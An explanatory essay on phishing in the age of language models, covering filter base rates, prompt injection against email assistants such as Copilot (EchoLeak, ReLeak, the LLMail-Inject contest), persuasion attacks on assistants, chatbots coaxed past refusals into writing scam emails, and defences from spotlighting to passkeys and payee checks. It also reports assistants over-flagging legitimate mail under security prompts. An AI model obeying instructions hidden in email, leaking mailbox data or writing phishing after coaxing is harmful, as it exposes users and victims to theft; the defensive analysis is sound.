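Qwen did noticeably worse on the private emails than on the public ones. Toth and colleagues suspected that its training data had included the public collections, a problem that may affect many such experiments. Gemini showed no such gap when given only the text. The labels in old collections aren't fully reliable either. One email was labelled phishing, but Gemini repeatedly classified it as not phishing, and it turned out to be a genuine enquiry from a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

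### Twenty-five false alarms for each phishing email

An accuracy of 95% on a balanced test can still mean an unusable filter, because most incoming mail isn't phishing. Let p be the share of mail that is phishing, t the share of phishing that the filter catches, and f the share of legitimate mail that it flags by mistake. Then

share of alarms that are real = p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose 1 email in 1,000 is phishing, and a filter catches 95% of phishing and wrongly flags 2.4% of legitimate mail, as Claude did in English. Out of 100,000 emails, 100 are phishing, and the filter catches 95 of them. It also flags 2,398 of the 99,900 legitimate emails, which is about 25 false alarms for every phishing email caught.

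The filter could flag no more than about 0.1% of legitimate mail if even half of its alarms were to be real. Researchers need a lot of legitimate mail to measure a rate that low. Hasan and colleagues' set of 200 emails contained 180 legitimate ones, so even a model that flagged none of them could plausibly have a true false-positive rate as high as 1.7%.

The same classifier is much more useful when other checks have already picked out suspicious mail. Suppose the filter applies it only to mail from unfamiliar senders with newly registered domains, and 10% of that mail is phishing. If the classifier's error rates stay the same, 81% of the messages it flags will be phishing. The text is then one piece of evidence among several, as it was in SpamAssassin and at Gmail.

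A company might accept some false alarms if the filter adds a warning instead of blocking the email. But people who see 25 mistaken warnings for each correct one will probably stop reading them.

### Detecting AI is not detecting fraud

A filter could try to detect whether a language model wrote an email, but this helps only to the extent that phishers use models more than honest senders do.

Suppose models write half of all phishing emails and a quarter of legitimate ones, and that a detector identifies model-written emails perfectly. Out of the same 100,000 emails, it flags 50 phishing emails and 24,975 legitimate ones. The chance that a flagged email is phishing is about 1 in 500, only twice what it was before, and the detector misses the half of the phishing that people wrote. If models also wrote half of legitimate email, the flag would not help the filter separate the two. If models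 wrote a larger share of legitimate email than of phishing, the flag would become a weak sign that an email was legitimate.

Treating AI prose as suspicious would also do the most harm to honest people who write in a second language and use a model to correct their mistakes. A classifier can learn this bias by accident. If its training data pairs LLM-written phishing with human-written office mail, it can score well by detecting whether a model wrote the email, and nobody will notice until it has to classify honest mail that a model wrote.

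Miao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?*, ran a simulation in which language models wrote both the phishing and the legitimate emails. The simulated employees were based on Enron's emails, and the attacker controlled one employee's account. They measured the chance that a detector would rate a random phishing email as more suspicious than a random legitimate one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

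When the attacker could read ten earlier emails and wrote to the employee's most frequent contact, Glimpse, a tool for spotting machine-written text, scored 0.51. Two classifiers trained to detect phishing scored 0.60 and 0.66, down from about 0.8 or more when the attacker had no earlier emails to imitate. Models playing the recipients scored 0.73, but fell to 0.46, worse than chance, when the phishing came from the account of their manager's manager.

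This is a simulation, and the three detectors may have been poor. But it plausibly shows the hardest case for a text filter. The attacker had real correspondence to copy, and a model also wrote the legitimate mail, so the filter had few differences to detect.

### What gave recent campaigns away

Companies that sell email filtering have more evidence about real attacks, but also a commercial interest in how they present it. Microsoft's *AI vs AI* (2025) describes the August 2025 campaign that hid code in an image file. Microsoft's own AI tool, Security Copilot, judged that a language model had probably written the code, which is a reasonable inference but not proof. The email was an ordinary file-sharing notice, and all the signs of AI were in the attachment's code.

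Microsoft says the filter didn't need those signs to stop the campaign. The emails came from a small business's hijacked account. They listed the same address as sender and recipient, and hid the real targets in blind copy. The attachment was an image file named to look like a PDF, and opening it led to a domain that Microsoft had already linked to phishing. A person could have made the same choices, and Microsoft concluded that such evidence is "largely unaffected" by whether a human or a model wrote the malicious code.

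That conclusion is convincing for this campaign, but Microsoft was describing an attack that its product had caught. The attacker had also made detection easier by using a domain with a record of abuse. A campaign without such clues would be less likely to appear in a company's report.

Proofpoint, another email-security company, was more pessimistic. According to The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026), it argued in October 2026 that AI is also weakening behavioural evidence, such as odd timing or a request that doesn't fit the conversation. In its main example, an attacker contacted more than 30 estate agents at one company, writing to each from a different account, about a different property and in different words. The attacker first asked ordinary questions, such as whether a viewing was possible that week,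 and only later asked every agent to join a video meeting.

Proofpoint was promoting a filter that judges an email's purpose, and it supported its claim with examples it had chosen itself. The estate-agent case is also weaker evidence than it appears, because thirty strangers all steered their conversations towards a video meeting. No single agent could see that pattern, but a filter that compared mail across the company might have detected the repeated request, much as earlier filters detected repeated words.

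A filter would have had little time to recognise the phishing from its text. In one thread, a meeting invitation followed 13 minutes after an enquiry sent at 2:58 a.m. The invitation's link was a genuine Google address that forwarded the reader to an unrelated site, so a check of the link's reputation found nothing wrong.

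## What changes when a language model reads the email?

A language model can read email for a mail provider's filter or as a person's assistant. Google's filter, for example, uses one to judge mail that users report as spam. Assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot search a person's mailbox to answer questions, and some assistants also reply to messages or click links.

In a traditional spam filter, a word in an email could only change the email's score. "Berkshire" helped spam get past Graham-Cumming's filter, but he would still have had to fall for the advertisement. A language model receives its user's request and the email's text as one sequence of words, and it can't reliably distinguish which one to follow. If the email contains a sentence addressed to the model, the model may treat it as an instruction, which is called prompt injection.

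If a language model that only classifies email follows an instruction injected into a message, it lets one bad email through. An assistant with access to the whole mailbox could send confidential data to a stranger before anyone has seen the email. An assistant can also fail without any injected instruction, by treating an ordinary phishing email as genuine, as a person might.

### Emails that gave Copilot orders

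In 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot they called EchoLeak. According to the United Nations University article *The Silent Threat Lurking in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, an email could cause Copilot to leak company data even if the user never opened the email. Microsoft listed the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 in the public register of software vulnerabilities.

On 3 December 2026, Simonovich (2026) published *ReLeak*, which describes three more attacks of this kind that the security company Cato Networks had found in Copilot. Each began with an email containing hidden instructions. Copilot read the email and followed the instructions only when the user asked an ordinary question that led it to search the mailbox. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reported that the stolen data left through an image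 address, a link to a saved file or a piece of code, depending on the attack.

Microsoft had fixed all three flaws between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knew of no real attack that had used them. The attacks described were researchers' demonstrations, although the headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) refers to a "campaign" to steal data. There is no evidence that ReLeak harmed anyone, but a victim who had never opened the email might not have noticed a leak. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the researchers thought "too little progress has been made" in the year since they had exposed a similar flaw.

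Criminals have started trying prompt injection too. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for it. In October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Barracuda had found phishing emails containing hidden instructions for AI assistants alongside a message meant for people. Spammers in 2004 similarly hid innocent words in white text for the filter to read. Finding these new emails doesn't show that any assistant obeyed the hidden instructions.

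### Phishing an assistant without giving it orders

*AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested whether persuasion alone could deceive email assistants. It excluded emails that told the model to ignore its instructions or imitated system messages. The assistant received one email at a time and chose an action, such as reporting it, archiving it, replying or clicking a link. It could also draft a reply.

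The researchers measured two rates. The detection rate, D, is the share of phishing emails that the assistant reported, archived, ignored or unsubscribed from. The compliance rate, C, is the share for which it clicked a link, gave away information or drafted an unsafe reply. They combined these into a score for the attacker:

J = 0.5(1 − D) + 0.3C + 0.2(1 − F₁)

F₁ measures how well the assistant separates phishing from legitimate mail, and equals 1 if the assistant makes no mistakes. For each of six assistants, a language model revised the instructions for writing the phishing emails over 25 rounds, and kept a revision only if J rose.

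All six assistants caught every phishing email taken from old public collections. They also did well on new emails that a model had written before any tuning. After tuning, four of the assistants did much worse.

| Assistant's model | Detection before tuning | Detection after | Compliance before | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 91.7% | 0% | 8.3% | 83.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 75.0% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 58.3% |
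| Grok-4.20 | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 45.5% | 0% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages come from very small batches. Qwen's 83.3% is 10 of 12 phishing emails. Each "after" figure is also the best of 25 rounds, measured on the same batch used to pick the best round, so some of the difference is probably luck. A fall from 11 of 12 detected to none is too large to dismiss as luck, but GPT-5.4's one unsafe response in 11 shows very little.

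Attacks tuned to one model worked less well on others. Among the four models that tuning had affected, the average detection rate was 20% for attacks tuned to the model itself and 49% for attacks tuned to one of the other three. Average compliance fell from 44% to 26%. The choice of assistant mattered more than the choice of attack. Claude Sonnet 5 caught every email in all six batches, whichever model the attacks were tuned to.

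Tan and colleagues also wrote a general set of instructions, based on what had worked across the six models, and tried it on nine models not used in the tuning. Four of the nine detected fewer than 10% of the phishing emails and complied with more than 45%. The other five caught at least 10 of 11 and complied with at most one. Some of these five flagged emails too readily. GPT-5.6 reported 5 of the 9 legitimate emails as phishing, though Claude Haiku 4.5 reported only one.

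The models recognised phishing more easily when it used pressure and claims of authority. When Tan and colleagues rewrote the general attack to rely on these tactics, GPT-5.4's detection rate rose from 25% to 100%. The more successful emails read like the next step in work already under way. A model that has learned from decades of phishing would be good at spotting the old signs, so a good score on old phishing is weak evidence that it will catch an email without them.

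The researchers in this experiment scored the action the assistant chose, without sending any real data. A real assistant might have other safeguards between choosing an action and carrying it out.

### One model, from under 1% missed to 97%

A company that sets up an email assistant gives its model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions about its role. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) measured how much these instructions matter by having 11 models, each under 10 different system prompts, decide whether to follow the link in each of 2,000 emails. This produced 220,000 judgments. Half of the emails were phishing. A model had written the emails, but the phishing links were real.

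When the prompt told GPT-4o-mini to put security first, it missed under 1% of the phishing but blocked about 83% of legitimate mail. When the prompt described a busy boss who valued efficiency, it missed 97% of the phishing. On average, the 11 models missed 7% of phishing and blocked 57% of legitimate mail with the security prompt, and missed 55% and blocked 26% with the efficiency prompt.

Litvak got much better results by telling the model in a new prompt to check whether the link led to the same domain as the sender's address. GPT-4o-mini then caught 93.7% of the phishing and blocked only 3.8% of legitimate mail.

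A phisher can pass this check by registering a domain for about $10 a year and using it for both the address and the link. The collection contained 73 such emails, and GPT-4o-mini caught only 30% of them. The average across all the models was 43%, compared with 81% under a plain prompt that didn't mention domains. The models relied too heavily on the check they had been told to use. One identified a link's path as unusual but still gave more weight to the matching domains.

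Like Lowd and Meek's more accurate filter, the models relied on too few clues, in this case because of a single sentence in the prompt.

The low false-alarm rate also depended on the test emails. In 98.4% of the legitimate ones, the links went to the sender's own domain, but real colleagues often send links to other domains, such as Google Docs or Zoom. GPT-4o-mini blocked 72 of 100 extra legitimate emails in which the domains didn't match.

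Litvak then let the models block an email with matching domains if something else looked wrong. GPT-4o-mini caught 77% of the 73 difficult emails and blocked 8.2% of legitimate mail. With the same prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 96% but blocked 68% of legitimate mail. A company that changes models can't assume its old prompt will still work.

Litvak argues that better prompts alone can't solve the problem, because an email doesn't show when a domain was registered. The argument is convincing, but the supporting experiment is weak. It retested three models on ten emails that had already fooled all three, and they were mostly fooled again.

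### Comparing prompt injection with good words

The best data on how many tries a prompt injection takes come from a public contest that Microsoft researchers helped to organise. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes how 839 participants sent 461,640 emails to a simulated assistant, trying to make it send a message its user hadn't asked for. An email succeeded only if the assistant retrieved it, the defences missed it and the assistant sent exactly the message required.

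The table compares this contest with the active good-word attacks of the early 2000s.

| | Active good-word attacks | Prompt injection in the contest |
|---|---|---|
| Tests needed | 3,083 to 4,262 to find a first list of good words | An average of 89 to 506 before a team's first success, depending on the detector |
| Transfer to other targets | Words found against Graham-Cumming's filter did nothing to Peters's | Between 23% and 58% of attacks worked on four other models |
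| After the defender's update | Attacks using the same word lists lost almost all their effect | The updated text classifier caught 49% of the new attacks |

The contest's participants needed fewer tests partly because they knew which defences they faced and learned after each attempt which steps had succeeded. The averages leave out teams that never succeeded, but a few teams that took thousands of attempts raise them. A list of good words was also more useful in one way, because a spammer could add it to any advertisement.

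In the first round, fewer than 1% of the emails succeeded, about 3,000 of 371,000. That is little comfort if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent probability q of success, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 0.8%, at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed about 55% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who subscribes to the same assistant as the victim can practise on it before sending the email.

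Transfer also matters more than it did with personal filters, because thousands of companies may use the same assistant. An email that works against one company may work against many. But the vendor can also protect all of them at once, as Microsoft did by fixing Copilot.

For the second round of the contest, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. The original text classifier had caught 60% of the first round's working attacks. The updated version caught 68% of those but only 49% of the second round's, so the participants had improved faster than the classifier. A separate language model that judged whether each email was an attack caught 99.4% of the first round's attacks and 96.5% of the second's. Both figures overstate how well it would catch attacks designed to evade it, because many of these attacks were aimed at other defences.

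Avoiding detection had a drawback for the attacker, as it had for spammers. About 19% of the emails the detectors caught had got the assistant to send a message, compared with 4% of those they missed. An instruction subtle enough to get past a detector is also easier for the assistant to overlook.

### Protecting an assistant

Some defences try to help the model separate its user's instructions from the email's content. In "spotlighting", software marks every part of the email and tells the model not to obey anything marked. Developers can also train a model to ignore instructions in the email. Meta trained one called SecAlign. Under 5% of the attacks in earlier tests succeeded against it, but 32% of those from the contest did. The earlier tests used a few hundred attacks built from templates, while the contest's participants wrote theirs by hand, often in the style of ordinary office mail.

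In the contest's hardest scenario, the attacker had to make the assistant find a profit forecast in another email and send it out. The table shows what share of the teams that tried this against GPT-4o-mini succeeded.

| Defence | Teams that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% |
| Spotlighting | 53% |
| TaskTracker, which checks the model's internal activity for signs that it has left its task | 44% |
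| Separate model as judge | 32% |
| All of them together | 17% |

In the second round, nobody got past the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini. Abdelnabi and colleagues changed several defences at once, so they couldn't tell which change had helped most. Running every defence on every email also takes more computation than running a text classifier alone.

Detectors struggle because legitimate emails are full of instructions too ("please send me the figures by Friday"). *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) mentions another approach, comparing what the assistant is doing with what its user asked for. This should catch an assistant that starts sending messages when its user wanted a summary. It would help less against the emails in AgentPhishing, because an assistant that handles an inbox is supposed to answer requests from colleagues.

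The most dependable defence is probably to limit what the assistant can do, since this doesn't require anyone to recognise the attack. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) divides the work between two agents. One reads the email and summarises it in a fixed format, but cannot send messages. The other can send messages but sees only the summary. An instruction hidden in the email no longer reaches the agent that could carry it out, but an accurate summary can still pass on the email's false claims, such as that a supplier has a new bank account.

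Limits on an assistant also have to cover every way data can leave. In the ReLeak attacks, Copilot could leak data by requesting an image from the attacker's server, without sending an email. Microsoft's documentation described a block on outgoing traffic from the area where Copilot runs code, but AIAIAI.FYI noted that the block had failed.

Developers can also make the assistant ask its user before it sends a message or shares a file. None of these experiments measured how well that works. It would not have stopped the ReLeak attacks as they stood, since Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026) reported that the victim didn't have to approve any permissions. When the assistant does ask, the user has to decide whether a plausible request from a colleague is genuine. About 10% of the employees at Braunschweig got that wrong when a model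 had personalised the email, even though they had been told to expect phishing.

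## Who can still cut off phishing or make a stolen password useless?

The internet suppliers that disconnected McColo and the banks that dropped spammers' online shops hurt the spam business without having to tell spam from legitimate mail. Phishers who use language models depend on other companies too. One may supply the model and another the phishing kit. The phisher also needs a login system that accepts the stolen password, and usually a bank that will move the money. Any of these companies could hinder the phisher, but some are much easier to replace than others, and some can act only if they recognise the fraud.

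### Nine scam emails and 108 volunteers

Companies that run chatbots train them to refuse requests for phishing emails. In 2025, Reuters journalists tested these refusals for *We set out to craft a phishing scam* by asking Grok, ChatGPT, Meta AI, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek for emails that would deceive older Americans. Most of the chatbots refused when the request made the fraud obvious, but all six eventually wrote such emails, usually after a little coaxing or an innocent-sounding excuse. The journalists then helped send some of the emails to older people who had volunteered for a study.

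The refusals were also inconsistent. Grok refused to write an email persuading older people to part with their life savings, then complied with the same request a few minutes later in a new chat. If a chatbot refuses nine times in ten, and each attempt is independent, somebody who asks ten times has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting at least one email, which is enough for a mass mailing.

The journalists produced several dozen emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely to work. Fred Heiding, the Harvard researcher who had led the earlier experiments on volunteers, sent them to 108 members of a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. The volunteers had agreed to join a study about emails but had not been told that it concerned phishing. Anyone who clicked on a link went straight to a page explaining the study. Heiding left out Gemini's emails because there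 were so few volunteers.

About 11% of the volunteers clicked. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) gives the numbers for each chatbot.

| Chatbot | Emails sent | Clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 91 | 8 |
| Grok | 83 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 0 |
| ChatGPT | 33 | 0 |
| Claude | 22 | 1 |

These results don't reliably rank the chatbots. ChatGPT's 33 emails got no clicks, but its true click rate could still be as high as 10%. The emails also used different pretexts, such as a charity or a discount programme, and pretexts made a large difference in the experiment by Bethany and colleagues. Reuters says the study wasn't designed to compare the chatbots.

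The 11% is the share of people who clicked on at least one of up to three emails. Per email, the rate was about 4.5% (12 clicks on 268 emails), close to the 3.9% for generic mail at Braunschweig and slightly below the 5.8% that the security company Proofpoint found for millions of test emails that its clients sent their own employees. The nine emails were the most persuasive of several dozen, which would have raised the rate, but people who know they are in a study about emails may be more careful than usual. The experiment included no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show whether the chatbots made anyone more likely to click.

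Heiding and Lermen's study is better evidence about whether models refuse to write phishing. They also sent 40 requests to each of six models and had another model judge whether the answers were phishing. Claude and GPT-5 were the least likely to help. The other four each complied with at least 70% of the requests in at least one of four categories.

One category consisted of requests that didn't mention fraud, such as one for a message from a grandchild in distress who needs money quickly. A real grandchild might want help with that message. The chatbot therefore has the same problem as a text filter, with even less information, because it isn't told who will send the email or where the link will lead. ChatGPT eventually gave Reuters emails that a real charity could have used harmlessly. It described them as ethical fundraising emails for a fictional charity, with places to insert a link.

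### What bans add, and which models they can't reach

Providers can also close accounts. They don't have to judge every message correctly, because they can look at what a customer does over weeks. Anthropic told Reuters that it had caught scammers using Claude for phishing and banned them. Heiding and Lermen cite a report by OpenAI that it had disrupted more than forty malicious networks. Neither statement shows how much phishing stopped, or how many of the banned customers opened another account, as spammers did at Hotmail.

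Much of the help criminals get from a model also looks innocent. Three people whom gangs had forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia told Reuters they had routinely used ChatGPT to translate, role-play and answer victims' questions. A provider that sees only a request to translate a friendly message has little reason to refuse it.

Refusals make some difference. GPT-4o, for example, turned down nearly 95% of requests to reword old spam. But when a criminal runs an openly downloadable model, the company that released it can't see the requests, close an account or take back the copy, and others can alter the model so that it no longer refuses. The Braunschweig researchers used only openly downloadable models.

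The phishing service EvilTokens used a version of Meta's Llama to summarise stolen email, according to *EvilTokens* (Devendorf, 2026). It also used other models, and SC Media attributed its rapid growth largely to AI. Microsoft named OpenAI as an important partner in shutting the service down, but didn't explain what OpenAI contributed. A provider's records may therefore help investigators even when its models fail to refuse criminals' requests.

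The law puts little pressure on providers to do more. A new Texas law, which Reuters cites as an example, makes it a crime to use AI-generated media in financial scams but does not hold the AI companies liable. Heiding and Lermen want governments to consider requiring providers to monitor for misuse and to pay for losses if their safeguards are inadequate. Such rules could improve the commercial chatbots but would do much less about copies of open models that criminals already have.

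### Closing the phishing services

Phishing services look more like McColo, because shutting one down interrupts many attackers at once. A few skilled people build the software and the fake pages, and hundreds of less skilled criminals rent them. Shutting down a service doesn't require anyone to examine the emails, except as evidence.

Microsoft went after three large services in little more than a year.

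| Service | Shut down | Reported scale | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaccoonO365 | September 2025 | At least 5,000 stolen logins since July 2024 | 338 websites seized |
| Tycoon 2FA | March 2026 | About 96,000 victims since 2023 | 330 domains seized |
| EvilTokens | September 2026 | Over 12,000 mailboxes since February 2026 | 50 websites seized, 150 more domains disabled, two arrests |

RaccoonO365 was a phishing subscription service based in Nigeria with more than 850 members on Telegram, according to BusinessWorld's *Microsoft seizes 340 websites linked to growing phishing subscription service*. Microsoft said each subscriber could enter up to 9,000 target addresses a day. A federal court in New York allowed Microsoft to seize the websites, and the internet-infrastructure company Cloudflare blocked more than 200 domains and accounts, according to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft and Cloudflare Dismantle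 RaccoonO365 Phishing Service* (2025).

EvilTokens appeared five months later. It broke into about 1,700 mailboxes a month, nearly five times the roughly 360 logins a month that RaccoonO365 is known to have stolen. The two counts aren't equivalent, and there is no sign that the same people were involved, but criminals had a new service to use soon after the older one closed.

The best figures on what happens after a takedown concern Tycoon 2FA, and they are discouraging. Microsoft (2026) held the service responsible for tens of millions of fraudulent emails a month, which reached more than 500,000 organisations. Okta, which sells login software, detected 11,199 attempts in July 2025 against Microsoft customers that also used Okta (*Tycoon 2FA phishing actors disperse, branch into new attacks*). The monthly number had already fallen by 92%, to 885, in the month before the takedown, but attempts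 rose in the weeks after it.

Okta sees only a small part of the traffic, so the total may have moved differently. But comparing the summer of 2025 with the spring of 2026 would credit the takedown with a decline that happened before it. Some of the criminals had probably just changed methods. Okta reported that it and Proofpoint had seen signs of attackers moving from services like Tycoon 2FA to the technique that EvilTokens sold.

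A rough way to estimate what a takedown achieves is

break-ins prevented = break-ins per month × months offline × share of customers who don't switch

Suppose EvilTokens stayed offline for four months, about as long as spam took to recover after McColo, and half its customers moved straight to another service. At 1,700 break-ins a month, the takedown would have prevented about 1,700 × 4 × 0.5 = 3,400 break-ins. That would be well worth a lawsuit, but nobody has measured the share of customers who switch.

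The arrests could have a longer effect, because the person who maintains the software is harder for a seller to replace than a domain, which costs about a dollar. British police arrested two men, aged 32 and 38, on suspicion of running EvilTokens. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals*, reported that both were out on bail while the investigation continued. Investigators also found that the operators had built the platform largely with code written by language models. If so, a competitor could build a similar platform faster than developers could build the older kits.

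In November, criminals were still using the same technique on a large scale. ThreatRoundup's *Device-Code Phishers Plant 468 Rogue Devices in 305 Entra Tenants* (2026) reports that the security company Huntress found 326 affected accounts at 305 organisations that month. Huntress did not connect the campaign to EvilTokens, and it can't see every attack, so the figure doesn't show whether the total number of attacks fell after September.

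### Why a passkey doesn't work on a fake site

A password works for anyone who knows it, so many companies also ask for a second proof, such as a six-digit code from the user's phone. But a victim can type that into a fake page too. The phishing kit Tycoon 2FA captured passwords and codes as victims entered them and used them at once on the real site. The attacker got a session token, the data that keeps a user logged in, and could reuse it without facing either check again.

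A passkey replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys. Suppose a customer has an account at bank.example:

1. When she sets up the passkey, her phone creates two keys for that domain. The bank receives the public key. The private key stays on her phone or in her password manager, and she never sees it.
2. When she logs in, the bank's website sends her browser a random number, called a challenge.
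3. The browser checks which domain it is connected to and looks for a passkey belonging to that domain. She unlocks it with a fingerprint or PIN, and her phone signs the challenge together with a record of the domain.
4. The bank checks the signature with the public key. It lets her in only if the signature is valid, the challenge is the one it has just sent and the domain is its own.

Suppose a perfectly written email brings her to bank-example.net. Her browser finds no passkey for that domain, so it has nothing to sign. The fake site could fetch a challenge from the bank and pass it on, as Tycoon 2FA passed on codes, but the browser would still look for a passkey for bank-example.net. Even if she is convinced that the site is real, she has no secret to type into it.

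The effect on a phishing campaign is easy to see in a simple formula:

accounts lost = emails × click rate × share who enter a password × share of those passwords that work

If 10% of recipients click, as in Braunschweig, and 44% of those enter data, as in the experiment by Bethany and colleagues, 1,000 emails would produce about 44 passwords. The two rates come from different universities and different emails, so the number is only illustrative. A better language model can raise both rates, but the stolen passwords won't give access to accounts that accept only passkeys.

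This protection fails if the site still accepts a password as a backup, because criminals can use a fake page to collect the password instead. They can also deceive the staff who help people recover lost accounts. *Passkey-themed social engineering leads to identity and cloud compromise* (Ramakrishnan, Vaghela and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who used passkeys as a pretext to break into accounts, set up lasting access and reach the victims' email and files.

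### Persuading the victim to approve the login

EvilTokens avoided the problem by sending its victims to Microsoft's real website. Its technique, device-code phishing, abuses a login method for devices without a proper keyboard, such as smart TVs or conference-room screens. Normally, the device displays a short code, and the user approves the device by entering that code on a phone or computer and signing in there.

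In the attack, the criminal starts the login and sends the victim the code, along with a reason to enter it. The victim signs in on a genuine page, which lets the criminal's session into the account. IntelFusions' *Microsoft disrupts AI phishing kit that hit 12,000 inboxes* (2026) explains that this works because the victim approves the login on a different device, and nothing ties the code to the session that asked for it. A passkey doesn't help, because the victim's browser really is connected to Microsoft and signs the challenge as usual.

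The technique is older than EvilTokens. In February 2025, Microsoft (2025) described a group, probably aligned with Russian interests, that used it with fake invitations to Teams meetings. The scale changed in 2026. Barracuda's *The EvilTokens phishing kit is driving the surge* (2026) counted more than 7 million device-code attacks in four weeks that spring. mnemonic, a security company that had followed the service since March, noted in *EvilTokens* that the service's pages ran on ordinary cloud services, which made them hard to block by reputation.

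EvilTokens offered 44 themes for its emails, from invoices to shared files, and an AI assistant that helped adapt them to the target. But AI was probably most valuable after the break-in, when the software could search a stolen mailbox for invoices and discussions of wire transfers, work out who could authorise payments, and recommend whom to impersonate. Microsoft's lawyer Steven Masada said this work used to take criminals days or weeks and now took minutes.

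Masada was describing an opponent in a lawsuit, and Microsoft published no measurements of how much more money the criminals made. Still, the claim is plausible, since language models summarise mailboxes well. In business email compromise (BEC), a criminal who spent a week reading one mailbox had to choose victims carefully, whereas software can read all 12,000. Better text filters on incoming mail would not affect this step.

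A company can prevent device-code phishing with a setting. ThreatRoundup advises administrators to block device-code logins wherever the company doesn't need them. If nobody in the accounting department signs in to a television, blocking device-code logins there disrupts no one's work, and an employee who believes the phishing email can't approve the attacker's login. Companies that use the codes for meeting-room equipment can allow them only for the equipment's accounts.

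Other settings limit what a criminal can do after getting in. In the November campaign, the attackers used their access to register their own device with the victim's organisation. Changing the password didn't remove the device, so the attackers could get into the account until somebody deleted it. ThreatRoundup recommends restricting who can register devices and how many each person can add, and asking for further proof of identity at registration.

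The same campaign shows that attackers still repeat themselves outside the text of their emails. Victims' approvals usually passed through home internet connections, none of which served more than two victims, so blocking those addresses would have been useless. But the automated logins that followed, to 361 accounts, came from only five addresses, which the attackers rotated every few days. Most of the false devices had names in the same format, and all of them reported the same outdated version of Windows. Rewriting the email would not have hidden any of this, although a careful criminal could easily change the device names.

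Existing warnings were less reliable. Huntress could check Microsoft's alerts for 47 of the victims. The right alert had appeared for 25 of them.

### Stopping the payment

If a criminal uses a hijacked mailbox to send new bank details to a supplier's customer, the customer's login protection doesn't help. The money still has to go to an account that the criminal controls, which gives a bank one more chance to stop it. One volunteer in the Reuters study, an 85-year-old retired doctor, had given his credit card details to a real scammer the previous Christmas, after an email about delivery fees for a package. His bank blocked the $200 charge, which it could do without seeing the email.

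Bank transfers are harder to stop than card payments, because the customer orders the transfer personally. Traditionally, banks sent the money to whatever account number the customer entered and ignored the name. With a payee-name check, the bank compares the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account and warns about a mismatch before sending the money. British banks began doing this in 2020, and banks in the euro area have had to offer it since October 2025.

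The check should catch a fake invoice that gives a well-known supplier's name and a stranger's account number, however the invoice is worded. But a warning leaves the final decision to the person the criminal has deceived. The email can explain the warning away in advance by saying that the supplier now uses a different company for its billing, or the criminal can open an account in a similar name.

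A delay gives that person time to find out. Companies can create their own delay by phoning the supplier, on a number they already had, whenever bank details change, whether or not the email seems suspicious. Suppose a company pays 40 new or changed accounts a month and each call takes ten minutes. At the average American wage that Heiding and colleagues used, $34.55 an hour, the calls cost about $230 a month, or $2,800 a year. The average reported BEC loss is about $123,000, so the calls pay for themselves if they prevent one such loss every 44 years.

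Liability rules can give banks a reason to look for criminals among their own customers. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into making a domestic transfer, up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. The receiving bank used to lose little when a thief emptied an account there. Now it can save money by closing thieves' accounts early, much as Visa's fines gave banks a reason to drop the shops that spammers advertised. The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and small charities, but not payments abroad or the larger companies that are the most tempting targets for BEC.

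## What happens when the deception leaves email?

An email sits on a server, at least briefly, before the recipient sees it. In that time Gmail can scan the text, check the sender's domain and compare the message with millions of others. The content of a phone call doesn't exist until somebody answers, so the phone company can refuse to connect a suspicious number but can't filter what the caller will say.

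Text messages (SMS) are the most like email, since mobile networks can read and block them before delivery. In an encrypted chat service such as WhatsApp, only the sender's and recipient's phones can decrypt the messages. The service can still detect that a new account has written to 500 strangers in an hour, which is the kind of evidence Gmail uses for sender reputation.

| Channel | Who can see the content | What the service can confirm about the sender | How reports come back | When it can block |
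|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | The mailbox provider | The domain | One click, often within minutes | Before delivery |
| Text message | The mobile networks | Often little, or a registered name in some countries | A report button or a forwarded text | Before delivery |
| Encrypted chat | The phones at each end | Control of an account or phone number | A report button, which may pass on recent messages | Usually after the first messages have arrived |
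| Phone call | The people on the call | The right to use the number, sometimes | After the call, if at all | Before it rings, using only the number |
| Video meeting | The participants, and sometimes the meeting service | The account, but not the face | Usually after the money has gone | Rarely |

Apple's iMessage and the RCS standard can carry encrypted texts, which the mobile networks' filters can't read. A criminal can also open with a harmless email and then suggest continuing on WhatsApp, so that the mailbox provider never sees the fraudulent request. SC Media UK's *AI fuels faster, more convincing messaging scams, report finds* describes a survey in which 63% of scams crossed platforms. The survey's methods are unclear, but its result is a reason to be careful with statistics that record only where a scam began.

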